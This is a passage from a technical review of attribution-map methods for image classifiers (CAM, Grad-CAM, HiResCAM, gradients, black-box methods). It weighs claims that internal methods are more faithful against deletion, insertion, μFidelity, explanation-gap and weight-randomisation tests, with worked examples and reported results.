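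The grid limits the detail any weighting can show. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that an object should cover about four cells, two in each direction, for the peak of the map to fall reliably inside it. Four cells are about 8% of the image on a 7-by-7 grid. In their experiments, adding a map from a finer layer began to help when objects covered fewer than roughly 3.3 to 4.5 cells. It raised the share of images whose peak fell inside the object by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest.

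Earlier layers give finer Grad-CAM maps, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that these maps locate objects less well. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but more across layers that shrink the grid. They attribute the poorer localization to earlier layers responding to local details instead of whole objects. Noise in the gradient may also contribute, because the backward pass to an earlier layer crosses the layers that shrink the grid.

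### Implementation invariance

Enlarging the map also assumes that each cell's content comes from the corresponding part of the image. A network's output doesn't guarantee this, because the assumption can hold for one network and fail for another that computes the same function.

Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give identical attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues reason that attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, without involving the steps in between. Training can also arrive at different weights for the same function depending on where it starts, and they don't want explanations to depend on the starting point.

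The gradient and integrated gradients satisfy this requirement, but CAM does not. For example, two networks with one feature map each receive the three-pixel image (4, 0, 0). The first network's filter copies each pixel. The second network's filter copies each pixel's left-hand neighbour, and the first position receives the last pixel. Both networks then average the feature map and multiply by 3, so both compute x₁ + x₂ + x₃ for every image.

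| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Last feature map | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Score | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient at the pixels | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| CAM, divided by Z | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |

For the second network, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map, which highlights the second pixel even though that pixel is black and contributes nothing to the score. HiResCAM's guarantee still holds, because the second cell of the feature map supplied the whole score. The error comes from placing that cell over the second pixel. The guarantee applies to positions in the feature map, and it extends to the photograph only if the network keeps features at the positions of the pixels they came from.

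Draelos and Carin consider the enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. This is plausible, since each filter covers only a small neighbourhood and a skip connection copies every value to the same position. But a filter can give most of its weight to off-centre values, and the resulting small shifts can add up over many layers. The assumption is weaker still for vision transformers, where attention can move information between any two patches.

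Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the axiom by warning that attributions may otherwise carry information about the architecture, information that Fel wants from internal methods. Which view is right depends on the question. An engineer inspecting the second network may want to know that the evidence is in the second cell. Someone who lays the map over the photograph is asking about pixels, and the two networks should get the same pixel attributions.

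Methods without derivatives also fail a simpler test of invariance. In a ReLU network, doubling a feature map's values and halving the next layer's weights for it leaves the output unchanged. The maps from CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM don't change either, because the smaller derivative cancels the larger activation. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM would give the feature map twice as much influence, because its activations double while the weight they assign it stays the same. Eigen-CAM's map can also change, since the main direction of variation depends on the scale of each feature map.

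### How much of the argument holds

CAM shows that an internal method can use the architecture. It can split the score exactly because the network is known to end in an average and a weighted sum. But multiplying the gradient by the activations at the same layer gives the same split, so gradients can use this structure too. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives as if global average pooling followed, even on networks that end differently.

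Using the architecture does not by itself make a map faithful. Eigen-CAM relies entirely on a hidden layer and can't distinguish between classes. Even an exact CAM can highlight the wrong pixels if the network has moved features away from their positions in the image. Fel's conclusion therefore needs evidence that trained networks keep features roughly in place and that the resulting maps predict how the score responds to changes in the image.

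Grad-CAM still needs the final part of the network to be differentiable. The output it explains can be a class score, a word in a caption or the answer to a question, but Selvaraju and colleagues require that output to be differentiable. As with the brightness threshold in the previous section, a jump affects Grad-CAM's backward pass only if it comes after the chosen layer. For example, if a network rounds its score to a whole number, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and LayerCAM return blank maps for almost every image.

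## Whether internal methods are more faithful

Fel concludes that internal methods agree more closely with what the model does. "What the model does" has at least three meanings, and they can disagree even for one input. Take the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2:

| Meaning of faithful | Question | Answer at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the local slope | How does the output respond to a small change in x? | It doesn't change |
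| Predicting the effect of removal | How far does the output fall if we set x to zero? | By 1, which is all of it |
| Following the computation | Which terms does the network add up? | The constant 1, because the ReLU outputs 0 |

Fel's argument relies on the third meaning because it favours internal methods for using the network's structure. Most published tests measure the second. The first two meanings concern slopes and removal effects, which depend only on the function the network computes. Under those meanings, reading a hidden layer helps only if its contents predict the function's behaviour better than a full backward pass does.

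Usefulness is separate from all three meanings. In the thesis's abstract, Fel reports that attribution maps were enough for people to identify biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones.

### Matching the slope

Potyka and colleagues call a map locally faithful in quality if slightly raising a feature with a positive attribution raises the probability of the class, and slightly raising a feature with a negative attribution lowers it. They prove that such a map can never contradict the sign of the gradient. From this and their result that only the gradient correctly predicts the size of small changes, they conclude that the gradient "should be the method of choice" for differentiable models with continuous inputs.

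If faithfulness means describing the model's slopes accurately, no internal method can be more faithful than the gradient. For example, if a pixel with a slope of −2 lies inside a region that Grad-CAM highlights, Grad-CAM gives it a positive attribution, even though its slope is negative.

The guarantee is mostly local. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a detector for unusual readings that outputs the probability σ(x²), where σ is the sigmoid. At x = −0.5 the probability is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers it to 0.50, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73, so no single sign describes both changes. If the probability only ever rises or only ever falls with a feature, the gradient's sign is correct at any distance, though its size may not be.

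They also tested attribution methods on logistic regression, a model whose weights show directly how strongly each feature counts. For three datasets, they compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by weight. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings:

| Data | Gradient | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Banknotes | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.07 |
| Breast tumours | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

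The gradient was bound to score 1.00, because in logistic regression it equals the weights times a common factor. SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values, was bound to score lower. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so a feature with an average value gets zero however large its weight. This makes SHAP a poor guide to slopes, but the test doesn't show that it is wrong about contributions.

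Potyka and colleagues warn against calling an explanation faithful just because it predicts the model's output well. Suppose a credit model gives lower scores to members of an ethnic group, most of whom have low incomes. An explanation that mentions only income may predict the scores accurately and still miss the discrimination. A similar objection applies to the tests in the next part.

### Removing pixels

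Muzellec and colleagues tuned their gradient filter using two tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces pixels with a baseline value in order of attribution, and insertion restores them in order of attribution. The score for each test is the area under the curve of the class probability, so lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. Muzellec and colleagues define faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. A random order has a faithfulness of about zero, because in both tests the network then receives random subsets of pixels of every size.

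μFidelity, their other test, is a correlation over many random sets of pixels between a set's total attribution and the drop in the score.

The three-pixel network illustrates all of this. For the image (0.3, 0.2, 0.9), the score is 1.4 and gradient × input gives (0, −0.4, 1.8). Its ranking is therefore third pixel, first pixel, second pixel. With black as the baseline, deletion compares that ranking with an alternative as follows, using the score instead of a probability:

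| Order of removal | Full image | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, first, second | 1.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Third, second, first | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

The second order scores better on deletion, although it ranks a pixel with an attribution of −0.4 above one with an attribution of 0. The first order scores worse because blackening the third and first pixels leaves (0, 0.2, 0). This image contains a step from dark to light that the original did not, and the network detects such steps.

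Removing only the first or only the second pixel raises the score by 0.4, while removing only the third lowers it by 1.4. These changes correlate at 0.99 with gradient × input and at 0.50 with saliency. Gradient × input therefore scores higher on μFidelity for this image, even though removing the first pixel also creates a new edge.

Large classifiers have the same problem on a larger scale, since they weren't trained on half-blank photographs. When the probability falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar look of the image. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues trust deletion least on brain scans, where the blank patches replace tissue whose texture matters for the diagnosis.

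Muzellec and colleagues checked how well a map can score without any knowledge of the network. They made random maps of two kinds, a smooth blob in a random place and the same pixels scattered over the image, and compared them with saliency:

| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.39 |
| Random scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.31 |
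| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.14 |

Saliency scores barely better than random speckle on deletion. Scattered blank pixels damage a photograph wherever they fall, so a speckled map gets a good deletion score almost regardless of which pixels it marks. Insertion separates the two much better. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, however, suggest that scattered removals do less damage to their brain scans than one compact patch, so the advantage of a speckled map may depend on the kind of image.

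### The comparison on ResNet50

Muzellec and colleagues compared the three families on 1,280 ImageNet images. The methods they tested included VarGrad, SquareGrad and HSIC. VarGrad and SquareGrad use noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, but VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients and SquareGrad averages their squares. HSIC hides random parts of the image and measures the statistical dependence between which parts are hidden and the model's output.

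The two middle columns give insertion minus deletion for two baselines, a constant value of 0 and random noise.

| Method | Family | Constant baseline | Noise baseline | μFidelity | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Gradient | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Gradient × input | Gradient | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.7 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradient | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 47 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 43 |
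| Guided backpropagation | Gradient | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 8 |
| VarGrad | Gradient | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 42 |
| SquareGrad | Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 42 |
| Grad-CAM | Internal | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Internal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 5 |
| Occlusion | Black-box | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 368 |
| HSIC | Black-box | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 456 |
| Sobol | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 578 |
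| RISE | Black-box | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 626 |

With the constant baseline, the internal methods beat saliency, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They don't beat every gradient-based method, since guided backpropagation ties with Grad-CAM, and VarGrad and SquareGrad are ahead of both internal methods. RISE does best but takes about 120 times as long as Grad-CAM. (Grad-CAM took longer than saliency here despite its shorter backward pass, presumably because of how the software implements it.)

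VarGrad's high score is peculiar because it beats Grad-CAM on a test of faithfulness but can't explain the three investments. In a linear model, the gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the input, so its variance is zero and VarGrad gives every input an attribution of zero.

The results with the noise baseline support Fel's claim better. Both internal methods score almost the same as before and outperform every gradient-based method in the table, while VarGrad loses more than half of its score and integrated gradients loses three quarters. Integrated gradients may have dropped partly because of its own baseline, if that baseline was the constant used in the first test. Either way, which family ranks higher depends on what the test substitutes for removed pixels, and nothing about the network makes one substitute preferable to the other.

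The ranking of methods also depends on the network. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, the scores with a constant baseline were 0.03 for Grad-CAM, 0.02 for Grad-CAM++, 0.11 for integrated gradients and 0.13 for RISE. Grad-CAM also scored lower than integrated gradients on μFidelity, at 0.26 against 0.49. Random speckle might score 0.03 on ResNet50, so the internal methods did little better than chance on ConvNeXt. Muzellec and colleagues did not test the internal methods on a vision transformer because they consider these methods limited to convolutional networks.

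Even on ResNet50, smoothness explains most of Grad-CAM's lead over saliency. The filter that removes fine patterns from the gradient can also be applied to a finished map, where it acts as a plain blur and uses no information about the network's layers. Blurring raised the saliency map's score from 0.18 to 0.28, closing 0.10 of the 0.13 gap to Grad-CAM, and raised SmoothGrad's from 0.23 to 0.32, just past Grad-CAM. Muzellec and colleagues did, however, tune the strength of the blur on the same metric. Smoothness alone isn't enough, since random blobs scored −0.018, but a smooth map in roughly the right place does well here whether or not it comes from a hidden layer.

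Muzellec and colleagues also rank the methods by a combined score. It adds insertion minus deletion to μFidelity, then subtracts the distance between the maps for an image and a slightly noisy copy of it. VarGrad and SquareGrad come first by a wide margin, mainly because their distances are about 0.003, while most others are between 0.2 and 0.7. On ConvNeXt, VarGrad's distance is 0.0000000001. Such small values suggest the distance depends on the scale of the map. If so, dividing every attribution by 1,000 would improve a method's rank without changing which pixels it highlights.

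### Methods that search for a good score

Black-box methods may have an unfair advantage in removal tests because they also build their maps by removing parts of the input. Muzellec and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, giving occlusion and the deletion test as an example.

Recent methods search directly for a ranking that scores well. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* divides an image into 64 regions. Its greedy search repeatedly adds the region that most raises the model's response, and its improved version first looks for a good starting set. Insertion measures nearly the same quantity that the search maximises. On images that ResNet-101 classified correctly, the improved version raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848, but the deletion score got worse, from 0.130 to 0.142. Muzellec and colleagues' combined measure, insertion minus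 deletion, therefore fell slightly, from 0.711 to 0.706.

The greedy search needs roughly 4,000 model runs per image, and its scores are best treated as an estimate of how well a ranking can do. LLaVA-CAM, a CAM-style method, falls far short of that. On questions about whether an object appears in a picture, it scored 0.765 on insertion and 0.774 on deletion for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and text as input, while greedy search scored 0.931 and 0.371. LLaVA-CAM's insertion score minus its deletion score is −0.01, about what a random order would get.

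### The layer and the method

Unlike saliency, Grad-CAM stops at a late layer and multiplies the derivative by activations. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) computes 12 attribution methods twice, once at the pixels and once at the last layer that still has a spatial grid, which makes it possible to separate the effects of these two differences.

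Their maps are also certified, meaning that small changes to the image provably can't alter them. For each of 100 images, they made 100 copies with added noise of standard deviation σ = 0.15 and marked the top K% of pixels in the map of each copy. A pixel counts as important only if the chance of its being in that top group is above τ = 75%, and as unimportant only if the chance of its being outside is. Pixels that meet neither condition get no label. The labels then hold for any change to the image of total size up to

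R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this allows for a change of 0.1 in one value, or of about 0.0003 in each of the 150,000 values. The guarantee is mathematically firm but covers only tiny changes.

Anani and colleagues tested ResNet-18 by deleting the certified pixels in order of importance. With maps computed at the pixels, deleting the top group reduced the network's confidence most for LRP and RISE and least for Grad-CAM.

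That result doesn't refute Fel, because people don't apply Grad-CAM at the pixels. The input image has only three "feature maps", one each for red, green and blue. Grad-CAM gives each colour a single weight, adds them up and removes any negative values, so the resulting map is a grey copy of the photograph and can't locate the evidence for a class.

At the last layer, where Grad-CAM is normally applied, deleting the first group of pixels changed the prediction for most methods. Anani and colleagues also tested whether the methods can find a class in a 2-by-2 grid of photographs from four different classes. With K at 10%, CAM and Grad-CAM placed nearly all their certified important pixels in the correct photograph. LRP and RISE did the same when applied at the input pixels, so good localisation doesn't require attribution at a hidden layer.

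When Anani and colleagues applied each method at the last layer, every method except the plain gradient and guided backpropagation localised well, including integrated gradients and gradient × input. In ResNet-18, average pooling follows the last feature maps, so the derivative is the same at every position and only the activations contain information about location. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage over saliency in this test therefore comes from using late activations, and other gradient-based methods gain it too when they start from the same layer.

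The two exceptions also give another reason to be wary of deletion. Their last-layer maps were grid-like patterns that located nothing, yet deleting pixels based on them made confidence drop steeply. Anani and colleagues attribute the drop to the damage that deleting pixels in these patterns does to the image.

### Noise or real dependence

If blurring a gradient improves its score, its fine detail may have been noise. Muzellec and colleagues argue for this by using the gradient to predict the model's output after a small change to the image, then repeating the prediction with filtered gradients. The error rose only slightly, even when they kept just the lowest frequencies. It was much larger when they replaced the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled copy of itself. They found similar results on ConvNeXt and a vision transformer.

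How much the fine detail matters in such a test depends on the changes it tries. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the gradient (3, 1, 3, 1), and a filter keeps only the average, (2, 2, 2, 2):

| Change to the four pixels | Predicted by the full gradient | Predicted by the filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0 |

The filtered gradient works perfectly for an even brightening but is useless for an alternating pattern, so a test that uses only broad changes can't detect that the model depends on fine ones.

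Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, take the opposite view, that the fine detail shows what the network really responds to. They trained small convolutional networks in which a smooth curve replaces ReLU:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

The larger β is, the closer the curve comes to ReLU. Expected frequency, the average of a map's spatial frequencies weighted by their strength, measures how grainy the map is. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the gradient's expected frequency was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with the curve at β = 0.9. The maps were not filtered, so the difference must come from the networks. Expected frequency also rose with β on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, over ten random starts each.

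Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed accuracy, 60% for Imagenette, so that the networks would be comparable. When they trained the networks longer, the smoother ones ended up less accurate. This may mean sharp responses help with classification, though they point out that standard weight initialization methods suit ReLU better.

Batch normalisation also made gradients considerably grainier. Skip connections had only a slight effect, which does not fit well with Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that they reduce shattering. In vision transformers, the effect of ReLU was reversed, with an expected frequency of 0.239 for ReLU and 0.248 for GELU, a smooth alternative.

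The two positions are compatible because the slope at a point and the effect of removing a patch are different quantities. The gradient's fine detail correctly describes how the network responds to small changes, including unnatural ones. Those responses may largely cancel across a whole patch, in which case they do little to predict the effect of removing it. In the earlier example x + 0.01·sin(1000x), the large swings in slope are real, but they barely affect how much the function changes when x moves by 1. Whether to call the detail noise depends on the size and kind of change that the explanation is meant to predict.

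### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues use this framework to argue that smoothing a map costs faithfulness. On their account, a method such as SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM explains a substitute model f̃ in place of the real model f. They define the explanation gap as

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

taken over the training data. The substitute is usually implicit, so they can't compute this directly. They measure instead how far a method's expected frequency lies from that of the plain gradient:

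| Method | Small network, ReLU | Small network, smoothed | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

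Grad-CAM has the largest gap on both pretrained ImageNet models. On the small network it comes second to SmoothGrad with ReLU and first with the smoothed version. (The paper prints an expected frequency of 1.133 for Grad-CAM on ResNet50. The plain gradient has 0.263 there, so the gap would be 0.870. A value of 0.133 would fit the printed gap of 0.130, so the leading 1 is probably a misprint.)

The gap measures something much narrower than faithfulness, so it is less direct evidence against Fel than it appears. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so the gap measures only how far other methods depart from the gradient. Using it therefore assumes the first meaning of faithful. For example, it can't show that the gradient misses saturation.

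The practical version of the measure is weaker still. It compares only average frequencies and gives the same result when a map is shifted or rotated, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. A saliency map turned upside down would have a gap of zero, even though it highlights the wrong pixels. Grad-CAM's gap of 0.130 on ResNet50 comes mostly from enlarging its 7-by-7 grid, which would make any map smooth.

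### Randomising the network

A map that follows the network's computation has to change when the computation changes. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the map each time. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized.

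Guided backpropagation nevertheless ties with Grad-CAM in Muzellec and colleagues' ResNet50 comparison, where both score 0.31. Even if a map would look much the same for a network that had learnt nothing, it can apparently do well in removal tests by outlining the objects in a photograph, because a classifier usually relies on those objects.

In 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied the test to ten CAM variants, using a brain tumour classifier and 60 scans. The table below shows the correlation between each map and its original after they randomised only the final classifier, which leaves the feature maps intact but makes the network unable to tell one tumour from another. The last column gives the average insertion score minus the average deletion score, both over 180 scans.

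| Method | Correlation with the original map | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| LayerCAM | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.00 | 0.15 |

Eigen-CAM never uses the final classifier, so its score had to be 1.00. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ do use it, but both discard negative derivatives, which probably explains their high correlations. Adding up many feature maps with only positive weights gives roughly the overall pattern of activation, whether the weights are trained or random. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM keep the negative weights, which distinguish one class from another.

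Internal methods therefore differ greatly, and the differences don't correspond to how much of the architecture each one uses. All five start from the same layer. The two that use the class score's derivative and keep its sign do best on both measures. Grad-CAM++ did slightly better than Grad-CAM on ResNet50 but does much worse here.

Low correlations are harder to interpret. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ignore the sign of the correlation, and two unrelated smooth maps will often correlate somewhat by chance, so 0.27 may be close to the lowest value a method can get. When they randomised deeper layers as well, most of the methods scored between 0.26 and 0.36, and the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. In principle, a method could also pass the test easily without explaining anything. A map of random pixels generated from the network's weights would pass because it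 would change completely with every new set of weights.

Failing a weight-randomisation test is more informative than passing it. Among the existing methods in one comparison, LayerCAM most often placed the peak of its map inside the tumour, on 31% of 859 scans, compared with 20% for Grad-CAM. But LayerCAM's map stays almost the same when the classifier's weights are random, so its accuracy in locating tumours is weak evidence that it shows why the network chose a diagnosis.
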